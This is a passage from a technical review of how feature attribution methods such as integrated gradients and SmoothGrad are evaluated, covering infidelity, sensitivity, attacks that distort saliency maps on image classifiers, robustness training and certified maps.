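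In this example, the best attribution is an average of IG scores computed from different baselines, weighted by the square of the perturbation's size. Yeh and colleagues describe the general formula as smoothing applied to IG. SG also takes an average, but of gradients near the input rather than along whole paths.

### The perturbations that Yeh and colleagues used

The simplest perturbation uses a fixed baseline, $I = x - x'$, which replaces the whole picture with, for example, a black one. With only this one perturbation, the matrix in Proposition 2.1 has no inverse, so many different attributions share the lowest infidelity.

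A noisy baseline adds random noise to the reference picture, so the perturbation is $I = x - (x' + \varepsilon)$. Each draw has a slightly different endpoint, which makes the result depend less on the exact baseline. The noise also makes the best attribution unique. But the perturbed pictures are still almost pure noise around black, and a network's response to them may be a poor guide to how it behaves on photographs.

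Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels loses very little information, because the neighbouring pixels still show what was there. They therefore removed squares at random positions, leaving most of the picture intact. The squares measured from 1×1 to 10×10 pixels on MNIST, 1×1 to 15×15 on CIFAR-10 and 10×10 to 30×30 on ImageNet.

They used the noisy baseline for maps without multiplication by the input and square patches for maps with it. A multiplied score already includes the distance the feature moves, so the predicted fall in the logit is the sum of the scores inside the patch. *Captum* (2020), which describes a library for explaining PyTorch models, implements global attributions in the same way. If the scores in a patch add up to 0.3 and removing the patch lowers the logit by 0.5, the squared error for that patch is 0.04.

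### How the perturbation decides the winner

Any of the three methods can rank first depending on the perturbation, even on $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$. The scores in the next table are the same as before (0, 0.159 and 0.5), and only the amount subtracted from the input differs.

| Amount subtracted | Plain gradient | SG | IG | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | **0** | 0.00025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
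| Any amount from 0 to 2, uniformly | 0.167 | **0.068** | 0.083 | 0.31 |
| 1 or 2, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.246 | **0.125** | 0.4 |
| Always 2 | 1 | 0.466 | **0** | 0.5 |

A step of 0.1 does not reach the bend, so the plain gradient correctly predicts no change. Subtracting 2 moves the input exactly to IG's baseline, so completeness guarantees that IG predicts the change correctly. When small and large steps are equally common, SG has the lowest infidelity.

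The row with uniform amounts uses the version of infidelity in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024), which cites Yeh and colleagues for the measure but multiplies each feature by its own random number between 0 and 1. In the one-feature example, this subtracts a uniform random amount between 0 and 2. Two studies can therefore rank IG and SG in opposite orders on "infidelity" without either making a mistake.

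Yeh and colleagues prove general results of this kind in four propositions:

| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity | Proposition |
|---|---|---|
| The whole difference from a fixed baseline | Any attribution that satisfies completeness after multiplication by the difference | 2.2 |
| One feature at a time, by a step that shrinks to zero | The plain gradient | 2.3 |
| One feature at a time, set to zero | The change in output when that feature is removed, after multiplication by the input | 2.4 |
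| Random subsets of features, with particular probabilities | Shapley values, after multiplication by the input | 2.5 |

Proposition 2.2 is weaker support for IG than it looks. An attribution that credits the entire change in output to one corner pixel also satisfies completeness and has zero infidelity, provided that the pixel differs from the baseline. With a fixed baseline, infidelity tests only the total of the scores, not how a method divides that total among the features.

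Shapley values are the scores from the method in economics that splits the output of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ evenly between the two features. In Proposition 2.5, the probability of removing a particular set of $k$ out of $d$ features is proportional to

$$\frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{k}\, k\, (d - k)}$$

Very small and very large sets therefore get the most weight. When all the features are removed, the expression divides by zero, which is usually treated as an infinite weight. This forces the scores to add up to the full change in output.

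The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ with baselines of zero shows the effect of that condition. Removing either feature or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the test removes one feature at a time, the best contributions are 1 and 1, even though they add up to twice the output. Under the distribution in Proposition 2.5, the contributions must also sum to 1, so the best compromise is 1/2 and 1/2, the Shapley values. IG gives 1 and 0, which isn't the best answer under either test.

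Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reach a similar result by comparing slopes instead of outputs. They treat an attribution as a linear model that should have the same slopes as the network over some set of nearby inputs. SG is the best such model for Gaussian noise around the input, because the average of a set of numbers has the smallest mean squared distance to them. The plain gradient is best when that noise shrinks to zero, and IG is best when a random factor between 0 and 1 scales the whole input.

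Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an attribution fits the model on one set of inputs, there is another set on which its error is at least $d$, the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over the whole input space. For a linear network, $d$ is zero, so a single attribution can fit the model on every set of inputs. For any other network, it makes sense to look for the most faithful attribution only after specifying the inputs on which it should be faithful.

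Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity can rank two explanations of the same output in the opposite order from tests that keep or delete the highest-scored features. They also conclude that a tester must justify the choice of perturbations by how the explanation will be used. If a radiologist wants to know which region of a scan led to a diagnosis, removing patches is a sensible perturbation. An engineer who wants to know which small edit would raise the score needs small steps, and the plain gradient is hard to beat on that test. The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes the perturbation distribution among the assumptions that studies should report for an attribution.

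### What rescaling removes

The values so far use the raw scores, without the best-fitting multiplier that Yeh and colleagues apply to each map. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) gives the formula for this multiplier, $\beta$, where $\Delta = f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the actual fall in output:

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[I^T\phi\,\Delta\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(I^T\phi)^2\big]}$$

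With one feature, rescaling removes the difference between IG and SG. For perturbations of 1 or 2, the scaling factor $\beta$ is 0.8 for IG and 2.52 for SG. Both scores become 0.4, and both methods have an infidelity of 0.10. The plain gradient's score stays at 0 under any rescaling, and its infidelity is 0.50. With many features, rescaling doesn't change the relative sizes of the scores, so infidelity still tests those.

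Substituting $\beta$ into the definition shows what remains:

$$\mathrm{INFD}_{\text{rescaled}} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\,(1 - \rho^2), \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[I^T\phi\,\Delta]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(I^T\phi)^2]\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]}}$$

The quantity $\rho$ is a correlation between predicted and actual falls, computed without subtracting their means. Rescaling therefore makes infidelity a measure much like the correlation that Ancona and colleagues used.

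Rescaled infidelity depends on $\rho$ only through its square, so the sign of $\rho$ has no effect. A map with every sign wrong gets the same rescaled infidelity as the correct map, because $\beta$ turns negative and reverses the signs. A program should report how often $\beta$ is negative, or give the raw infidelity alongside the rescaled one.

The factor $\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$ is also the infidelity of a map of zeros, which predicts no change in the output for any perturbation. Dividing a method's infidelity by this factor gives the unitless share of the output change that the method fails to predict. For perturbations of 1 or 2 without rescaling, the share is 100% for the plain gradient, 49% for SG and 25% for IG, and no method could get below 20%.

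### Max-sensitivity

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the map that a method produces at $x$. Max-sensitivity is the greatest distance between this map and the map at any input within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|$$

Yeh and colleagues let each pixel's value change by at most $r = 0.1$. They sampled 50 random images within that range, computed a map for each, scaled all the maps to length 1, and took the largest Euclidean distance from the original map.

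A Lipschitz constant is the more familiar way to bound how fast something changes. It divides the change in the map by the distance between the inputs:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{Lips}}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \sup_{\|\delta\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(x + \delta) - \Phi(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

This ratio can grow without limit for plain gradients of ReLU networks as the input approaches a point where the slope jumps. For example, the slope of $\min(x, 1)$ drops from 1 to 0 at $x = 1$. From $x = 0.95$, a step just over 0.05 changes the slope by 1, so the ratio is about 20. From $x = 0.999$, it is about 1,000. Max-sensitivity doesn't divide by the distance, so it equals 1 at both points. It is finite whenever the scores are bounded, and random sampling can estimate it. Where the Lipschitz ratio is finite, max-sensitivity is at most $r$ times that ratio.

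At $x = 0.95$ with a radius of 0.1, the input can lie anywhere from 0.85 to 1.05. The next table gives the results without scaling to length 1. Its last column divides by the size of the original map, as Captum does.

| Method | Score at 0.95 | Score at 1.05 | Max-sensitivity | Divided by the score at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| IG, average gradient | 1 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
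| SG | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0.040 | 0.077 |

Both averages remove nearly all of the jump. SG is slightly more stable than IG in absolute terms but less stable relative to its size, so which method is better depends on the version of the measure. When there is only one feature, the scaling that Yeh and colleagues use turns every positive score into 1, so it would give both methods a perfect 0. Anyone comparing published max-sensitivity values has to check which version and radius produced them.

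Random sampling can underestimate a maximum but never overestimate it. At $x = 0.901$ with the same radius, only 0.5% of the range lies beyond the bend. There is a 78% chance that all 50 random points miss that part, in which case the estimate for the plain gradient is 0 instead of the true value of 1.

The gap can be larger for pictures. Suppose a map changes most when all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit move by the full 0.1 in one particular pattern of brighter and darker. The best of 50 random pictures typically moves only about a twentieth as far in that direction, because most of the random pixel changes cancel. Max-sensitivity as Yeh and colleagues estimate it therefore measures how much the map changes under ordinary noise rather than in the worst case.

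### Why smoothing can lower both measures

An attribution that changes much faster than the model must make bad predictions somewhere nearby. For example, if we subtract 0.5 from the input of $\min(x, 1)$, the output falls by 0.5 from $x = 0.95$ and by 0.45 from $x = 1.05$. The plain gradient predicts falls of 0.5 and 0, so it is exactly right at 0.95 but off by 0.45 at 1.05. SG predicts 0.26 and 0.24, which is wrong at both points, but its mean squared error is about half that of the gradient.

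Yeh and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the largest infidelity at any input close to $x$. They show that this infidelity must be large whenever the predictions vary far more than the model's output does. Reducing excess variation in the map therefore removes one cause of infidelity, though a particular reduction may not help.

Their Theorem 4.1 covers max-sensitivity. Let $\Phi_k(x)$ be the average of the maps at random points $z$ around $x$, where $k$ gives the probability of each point. SG is the case in which $\Phi$ is the plain gradient and $k$ is Gaussian. Then

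$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi_k, f, x, r) \le \mathbb{E}_{z \sim k}\big[\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, z, r)\big]$$

The bound holds because moving the input by $u$ moves every point $z$ by $u$, so the change in the average map is the average of the changes in the individual maps. The length of an average is at most the average of the lengths, and each length is at most the max-sensitivity at its point.

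The right-hand side is an average over the neighbourhood, so smoothing can still increase max-sensitivity at a particular input. At $x = 2$ with a radius of 0.1, the plain gradient of $\min(x, 1)$ has a max-sensitivity of 0. Smoothing raises it to 0.025, within the theorem's limit of 0.048. The proof also applies only to unscaled maps, so the inequality does not carry over to the maps in Yeh and colleagues' experiments, which they scaled to length 1 after smoothing.

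They illustrate the effect on infidelity with a function of two features, $a$ and $b$. Let $m$ be the whole-number part of $|a - b|$:

$$f(a, b) = \begin{cases} \max(a, b) - m/2 & \text{if } m \text{ is even} \\ \min(a, b) + (m + 1)/2 & \text{if } m \text{ is odd} \end{cases}$$

With $a$ fixed at 20, the output alternates between staying level and rising as $b$ increases towards 20. It stays level from $b = 11$ to $b = 12$, rises by 1 from $b = 12$ to $b = 13$, and so on. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so $b$ appears irrelevant, yet raising $b$ to 15.9 raises the output to 18. At (20, 12.1) the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1). Averaging the gradient over a very large region gives about (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, which is stable and correctly predicts the rise of 2.

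The example depends on the large region. With the smoothing radius of 0.2 used in the paper's experiments, SG at (20, 11.9) gives about (0.72, 0.28) and predicts a rise of 1.1. At (20, 11.5), no noisy copy leaves the level part, so SG gives the same (1, 0) as the plain gradient. Smoothing helps here only if the noise is wide enough to cover several steps of the staircase. If $b$ increases only slightly from 11.9, say by 0.05, the plain gradient correctly predicts no change, while SG wrongly predicts a rise.

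### Testing Theorem 4.2

Theorem 4.2 is meant to say when smoothing lowers infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim k}\big[\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, z)\big]$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are each the largest value of a ratio over all inputs $x$. Both ratios have the same denominator, the mean squared error when the maps at neighbouring points $z$ are used to predict the output changes at $x$. The numerator for $C_1$ is the mean squared difference between the output changes at $z$ and those at $x$, so $C_1$ is small if the model responds to perturbations similarly throughout the neighbourhood while the maps fluctuate. The numerator for $C_2$ averages the errors of the neighbouring maps before squaring. $C_2$ is never above 1, and it is small if some maps overestimate the output changes and others underestimate them, because the errors then cancel.

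If the factor in front is at most 1, the smoothed explanation's infidelity is no higher than the neighbourhood's average. Yeh and colleagues add that this average is usually very close to the infidelity at $x$.

The condition attached to the theorem is wrong as printed. Yeh and colleagues require $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.707), including in the NeurIPS version. But $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$ is positive only if $C_1$ is below 1/4. At $C_1 = 0.707$ it equals −0.68, so the theorem would put a mean of squares below a negative number, which is impossible. The error occurs where the proof divides an inequality by $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$, which is valid only when that quantity is positive.

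The gap between 1/4 and 0.707 matters even for the simplest example, $\min(x, 1)$. At $x = 2$, with perturbations of 1 or 2 and noise of standard deviation 1, the ratio behind $C_1$ is 0.668. This satisfies the printed condition at this point but makes the factor negative. The ratio grows without limit further to the right of the bend, so the theorem does not apply to this function. Smoothing still lowers the infidelity at $x = 2$ from 0.50 to 0.246.

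A small change repairs the theorem. Applying the triangle inequality to the same quantities gives the factor

$$\frac{C_2}{(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2}$$

which is valid for every $C_1$ below 1 and is always smaller than the original factor where both are valid. The repaired version still guarantees an improvement only under demanding conditions. With $C_1 = 0.01$, $C_2$ must be at most 0.81. With $C_1 = 0.25$ it must be at most 0.25, and at the printed limit of 0.707 it must be at most 0.025, which means that the neighbours' errors cancel almost completely. The theorem therefore cannot replace measuring whether smoothing helps on a particular network.

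Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove a seemingly opposite result: smoothing a model makes its explanations more robust, but SG can become less faithful as it becomes more robust. Much of the conflict comes from how "faithful" is defined. According to Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tan and Tian's measure of faithfulness amounts to closeness to the plain gradient when the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. The plain gradient is perfect by that measure, so smoothing can only reduce faithfulness. Smoothing can improve infidelity when the perturbations are large, because the plain gradient often predicts their effects badly.

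Even so, enough smoothing does trade faithfulness for robustness. Tadesse and colleagues found that changing SG's noise setting can shift both in unintuitive ways, so a user cannot rely on it to exchange one for the other. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trace noisy gradients to sharp transitions in ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels. They conclude that methods which smooth an explanation by substituting a surrogate model make it less faithful.

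### The constant explanation

The most obvious objection to max-sensitivity is that a map that is the same for every picture gets a perfect score. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that naively minimising sensitivity leads to this trivial explanation. A similar problem appeared in *Time to Focus* (2022), a benchmark for time-series models, where the method Dynamask had a sensitivity of zero but did poorly on a test that ranked features by importance and measured the drop in accuracy.

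Yeh and colleagues raise the objection themselves, and add that a good attribution may have to change quickly because the model does. They reply that max-sensitivity is only a partial measure, and that reducing it is an improvement only if infidelity does not rise as a result. A constant map that has low infidelity at one input can have high infidelity at another. For $\min(x, 1)$ with perturbations of 1 or 2, a constant score of 0.4 gives the lowest possible infidelity at $x = 2$, which is 0.10. At $x = 0.5$, the function has a slope of 1 over the full range of each perturbation, and the same score has an infidelity of 0.90.

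Reading the two measures together does not always produce a winner. At $x = 2$, with a radius of 0.1 and no scaling of the maps, they rank the three methods in exactly opposite orders:

| Method | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity, perturbations of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.50 |
| SG | 0.025 | 0.246 |
| IG, average gradient | 0.026 | 0.125 |

The plain gradient is stable here only in the way that a constant map is. SG and IG are almost equally stable, but IG's infidelity is about half of SG's, so a user who cares about removing the feature would reasonably choose IG. A method that does better on both measures is easier to recommend, if the perturbations suit the question.

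## Stability when the input is changed on purpose

Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity from 50 random pictures, which can easily miss the nearby picture that distorts a map most. In *Smoothed Geometry*, Wang and colleagues give this as the main difference between their work and Yeh's, and they consider the problem especially serious for inputs as large as ImageNet pictures.

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the worst change moves every value by the full permitted amount in one particular pattern, the best of 50 randomly changed copies typically gets about 1/300 of the way to that change, compared with about 1/20 for an MNIST digit. Getting twice as far with the colour picture takes well over 100,000 random copies. If the map changes abruptly a tenth of the way to the worst change, no realistic number of random copies will reveal it, but a search that works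 out the pattern can.

### What an attribution attack changes

An attribution attack alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice but changes the attribution map a great deal. The network's answer stays the same, unlike in an ordinary adversarial example. Wang and colleagues give the example of a medical image classifier whose map an attacker shifts to an irrelevant part of the scan. The diagnosis would not change, but a doctor who used the map to check it would be looking in the wrong place.

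Ghorbani, Abid and Zou introduced several of these attacks in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019). One pushes the highest-scored pixels out of the top *k*, and another moves the map's centre of mass. *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) also required the network's outputs to stay close to their original values, in addition to keeping the predicted class the same. This makes the test fairer, because a faithful map may rightly change if the probability of the class falls from 99% to 51%.

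A successful attack proves that a map is unstable. Proving that a map is stable requires a mathematical bound, because a failed attack is only weak evidence of stability, and a better search might have succeeded.

### A guarantee for smoothed gradients

Wang and colleagues measure attribution robustness with a Lipschitz constant $\lambda$, the largest ratio of the change in the map to the change in the input, for input changes of size up to $\delta$. A lower $\lambda$ means a more stable map.

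SG equals the gradient of a blurred model, and blurring rounds off the sharp bends where gradients jump. Dombrowski and colleagues had already linked SG to smoother models. For a network with one hidden layer, they replaced ReLU with a rounded version called Softplus and found that the new network's saliency map closely matched the original network's SG map. Wang and colleagues extend the argument to any model whose output stays between $-F$ and $F$. For SG with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that

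$$\lambda \le \frac{2F}{\sigma^2}$$

everywhere in the input space. With $F = 1$, the bound is 8 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 2 at $\sigma = 1$. It does not depend on the number of pixels.

For the saliency map, their proof gives the bound $2L/d$, where $L$ is the model's steepest slope within the radius and $d$ is the distance to the nearby input with the largest ratio of map change to distance. They summarise this as a bound proportional to $L$, which is too optimistic because $d$ can be tiny. Near the bend of $\min(x, 1)$, for example, this ratio grows without limit although the slope never exceeds 1.

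SG's bound is lower than the saliency map's whenever

$$\sigma > \sqrt{\frac{\delta F}{L}}$$

With $F = L = 1$ and a radius of 0.1, the noise must exceed 0.316. Quadrupling the radius doubles the required noise, and making the model four times as steep halves it.

A smaller theoretical bound does not mean that the map is more stable in practice. A function that equals $x$ between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range is an example. The table uses a radius of 0.1 and noise of 0.5, which is above the threshold.

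| Input | Saliency map, bound | Saliency map, actual λ | SG, bound | SG, actual λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 0.04 |
| x = 0.95 | 40 | 20 | 8 | 0.80 |

At $x = 0$ the slope is 1 throughout the neighbourhood, so the saliency map doesn't change and is more stable than SG, although its bound is higher. Near the bend at $x = 1$, SG is 25 times as stable as the saliency map. Experiments are needed to determine which case is more common in real networks.

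The bound is also very loose at the scale of real attacks. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the output lies between −1 and 1, and $\sigma = 0.2$, so that SG's bound is 50. Changing all 150,528 values by 2/255 moves the picture a distance of 3.0, and the bound allows the map to change by up to 152. But at this noise level no SG map can be longer than 4, so two of them cannot differ by more than 8. The theorem explains why more noise tends to help, but it gives no useful guarantee against attacks of this size.

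### Attacks on photographs

Wang and colleagues attacked each method directly on 500 pictures from CIFAR-10, 500 from a set of flower photographs and 1,000 from ImageNet. They used a ResNet-20 network for the first two sets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The two attacks were Ghorbani's top-*k* attack and Dombrowski's, which they call "manipulate". Each could change a colour value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. IG used a zero baseline, and both IG and SG used 50 gradients per map. Wang and colleagues multiplied the saliency and SG maps by the input, as IG always does.

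Four metrics compare the maps before and after each attack. Overlap measures how many of the top-scored pixels stay the same, and rank correlation compares the order of all pixels. The other two are the shift in the map's centre of mass and the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the maps. Each number below is the area under a metric's curve across the four attack sizes, with attack size on a logarithmic scale. Overlap and correlation can be at most 3. Each cell gives the result for the top-*k* attack first and the manipulate attack second.

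| Pictures | Metric | Saliency map | IG | SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| | Rank correlation (higher) | 1.85 / 1.82 | 1.96 / 1.95 | 1.67 / 1.70 |
| | Centre shift (lower) | 2.93 / 2.93 | 3.05 / 2.83 | 1.97 / 1.83 |
| | Cosine distance (lower) | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| Flower | Overlap (higher) | 0.97 / 1.08 | 1.39 / 1.51 | 1.72 / 1.48 |
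| | Rank correlation (higher) | 2.26 / 2.27 | 2.41 / 2.43 | 2.31 / 2.24 |
| | Centre shift (lower) | 4.10 / 3.88 | 3.80 / 3.35 | 1.61 / 2.47 |
| | Cosine distance (lower) | 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.28 / 0.36 |
| ImageNet | Overlap (higher) | 0.73 / 0.72 | 1.05 / 1.02 | 1.38 / 1.45 |
| | Rank correlation (higher) | 1.73 / 1.73 | 1.90 / 1.89 | 2.08 / 2.10 |
| | Centre shift (lower) | 22.45 / 21.98 | 14.17 / 14.36 | 9.74 / 8.26 |
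| | Cosine distance (lower) | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.49 / 0.47 |

Dividing each area by 3 gives the average overlap. Under the top-*k* attack on ImageNet, this was about 24% for the saliency map, 35% for IG and 46% for SG. SG was the most stable of the three, but even its maps changed substantially.

Wang and colleagues conclude that SG is more robust than both the saliency map and IG on most metrics. The claim under test groups IG with SG, but their conclusion does not. IG did better in their results than that conclusion suggests, since it beat the saliency map in 23 of the 24 comparisons and SG did so in 21. When IG and SG were compared with each other, SG won 16, IG won seven and one was a tie.

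SG's lead over IG comes almost entirely from ImageNet, where it won all eight comparisons. On the two sets of smaller pictures, SG won eight comparisons, lost seven and tied one, and on CIFAR-10 it had the worst rank correlation of the three methods. The ImageNet tests used larger pictures and a different network, and Wang and colleagues also used twice as much noise there, 20% of each picture's pixel range instead of 10%. Any of these could explain the difference in results.

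They also tested Uniform Gradient, a version of SG that draws its noise from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian. Yeh and colleagues' SG also uses uniform noise. On ImageNet, Uniform Gradient beat Gaussian SG in all eight comparisons, with a cosine distance of 0.41 under both attacks. Its overlap of 2.94 on CIFAR-10 is close to perfect, but hard to reconcile with its other results under the same attack, which were about the same as the saliency map's.

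### Attacks that carry over to another method

Attacking IG or SG takes far more computation than attacking the saliency map, because every map needs many gradients. An attacker could save this effort by attacking the saliency map and hoping that the altered picture also distorts the other two. Wang and colleagues tried this on 200 ImageNet pictures, using an attack that moves the saliency map's centre of mass:

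| Metric | Saliency map (attacked) | IG | SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (higher is better) | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.44 |
| Rank correlation (higher) | 1.73 | 1.87 | 2.12 |
| Centre shift (lower) | 24.41 | 17.34 | 8.99 |
| Cosine distance (lower) | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

IG changed more than SG on every metric, probably because IG does not smooth the model around the input. If two nearby inputs lie on opposite sides of a ridge in the model's output, the gradients along the straight lines from the baseline to each input can be quite different.

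These figures also suggest that the direct attacks may have been weak. SG's overlap was 1.44 when the attack targeted the saliency map, and 1.38 and 1.45 when the attacks targeted SG itself. IG shows the same pattern. The comparison is rough because the pictures and the attackers' goals differed, but targeting SG directly seems to have helped the attacker very little. A stronger search might find pictures on which SG does worse, which could shrink its measured lead.

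### Tabular data, digits and graphs

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, tested the three methods on other kinds of data. They changed the inputs to try to push the most important features out of the top *k* without changing the prediction. They set *k* to 8 for three tabular datasets, using small two-layer networks as classifiers, and to 50 for pairs of MNIST digits and two sets of graphs from medical diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of top features that stayed in the top *k* after the attack, for networks with standard training.

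| Data | Plain gradient | SG | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (tabular) | 87.6 | 94.0 | 71.8 |
| Bank (tabular) | 83.0 | 90.0 | 88.1 |
| COMPAS (tabular) | 84.2 | 92.9 | 94.7 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 67.9 | 82.8 |
| ADHD (graphs) | 45.5 | 39.0 | 56.9 |
| BP (graphs) | 69.4 | 59.6 | 60.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that SG and IG are more robust than the plain gradient for most of their models. On the standard networks, each beat the plain gradient on four of six datasets. But on Adult, IG was less stable than the plain gradient for all 11 training methods in the study, and on BP the plain gradient beat both SG and IG by more than eight points.

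Multiplication by the input may account for part of IG's poor result on Adult. For the tabular data, Chen and colleagues multiplied by the input when computing IG scores but used absolute gradients without multiplication. In the linear model $f = x_1 + x_2$, the gradient is always (1, 1), so no attack can change it. With a zero baseline, IG's scores are the inputs themselves, so at (0.50, 0.51) a change of 0.02 in one feature can reverse their order. A stability test should compare only scores of the same kind, either local (without multiplication) or global (with it).

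In the same experiments, stability depended on the attacker's goal. When the attack maximised the squared distance between the gradient maps before and after, 99.7% of the top features on COMPAS and 81.1% on ADHD remained among the top features. The attack on the ranking reduced these shares to 84.2% and 45.5%. Because a map that looks stable under one attack can fail under another, users who read only the top few features need the ranking test.

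### Making the model more stable

Changing the model can improve stability more than changing the attribution method. Wang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples. Under the top-*k* attack, the plain saliency map's overlap rose from 0.73 on the standard network to 2.22 on this one, higher than the 1.38 for SG on the standard network. IG now had more overlap than SG, at 2.55 compared with 2.30. Across both attacks, IG did better than SG in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. The finding that SG is more robust than IG therefore applies to networks with standard training.

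Adversarial training is slow, so several groups have looked for faster ways to get stable maps. Wang and colleagues added a penalty on the model's sharpest curvature around each training picture. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the saliency map's cosine distance under the top-*k* attack from 0.70 to 0.45. Another method, which trains for stable IG maps, reduced it to 0.12, but its training accuracy was only 49.5%, compared with 81.2% for the curvature penalty. Chen and colleagues' training method also widens the score gap between the top features and the rest, so that a small change is less likely to reorder them. It raised the share of the plain gradient's top features that stayed at the top from 59.0% to 85.7% on MNIST and from 45.5% to 71.6% on ADHD.

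Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, can have a similar effect with almost no extra computation. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue that a high learning rate steers training towards flatter solutions, whose gradients also change less when the input moves. They scaled plain-gradient maps to length 1 and searched for the nearby picture whose map differed most, penalising changes in the output. For a ResNet-50 trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a higher learning rate reduced this measure of sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10. Without the penalty, these values would correspond to angles of about 36 and 6 degrees between the maps. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%.

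A vision transformer showed a smaller effect, with its sensitivity falling from 0.11 to 0.07. The effect often did not carry over to maps built from attention weights, which are among the most common explanations for transformers. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on small datasets, so it is unclear how much the learning rate would help with large pretrained models.

The comparison also included a version of the constant explanation. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function after training reduced the ResNet-50's sensitivity to 0.00, but its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Robustness scores should therefore be reported with the model's accuracy.

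Because the network so strongly influences the result, a poor result may reflect the network more than the attribution method. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make this objection to tests based on small input changes in *Rethinking Robustness*. In one of their examples, uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel changed the network's answer for about half the noisy copies of a picture. A map that stayed the same when the answer changed would have failed to reflect the network's behavior.

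Kiourti and colleagues compare maps only between pictures that the network treats as similar, meaning that the logit of the predicted class barely changes. They train a small image generator for each picture to produce similar ones, then average the distance between the maps. They tested this on well-trained and badly trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. Under an older sensitivity measure, IG came last among the methods on the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the bad one, but under their own measure the order stayed the same. They take this as a sign that their measure reflects the attribution method rather than the network. But the measure uses raw distances, so methods with larger attribution scores will tend to do worse on any network, and that alone could keep the order constant.

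In these tests, smoothed gradients were the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients had low robustness and higher fidelity. The tests measured fidelity as the correlation between the summed scores of removed features and the resulting change in output, which suits the multiplied scores of integrated gradients. Even so, the low fidelity of smoothed gradients is a reason not to choose them for their stability alone.

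### Certified maps

Randomised smoothing can guarantee stability. It adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and takes a majority vote of the model's answers, and the vote provably stays the same for all inputs within a certain distance. Levine, Singla and Feizi applied the idea to attribution in 2019 with a modified SG. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends it to individual pixels. It treats the attribution map as a segmentation, which gives every pixel a label, and certifies each label separately. Earlier certificates covered only the map as a whole, so users could not tell from them which parts to trust.

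The certified distances are short. With two labels, such as "important" and "unimportant", the guaranteed radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58. The smallest attack in Wang and colleagues' experiments can move an ImageNet picture by up to 3.0, about five times as far. The guarantee also covers only the labels chosen by vote, so it does not make the original saliency or IG map more stable.

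## Removing and adding pixels: necessity, sufficiency and proportionality

A stable map can still highlight the wrong pixels. The usual check is the deletion test, which blanks out the map's highest-ranked pixels and measures how fast the output falls. *Interpreting Interpretations*, one possible source of the claim under test, bases four measures on this idea. Other researchers dispute whether blanking pixels is a sound test.

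### The deletion test and its reverse

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Compute the map and sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the highest-scored pixels with a fill value, such as black, and record the network's output for the class.
3. Replace the next group of pixels, and continue until none are left.
4. Plot the output against the number of replaced pixels and measure the area under the curve.

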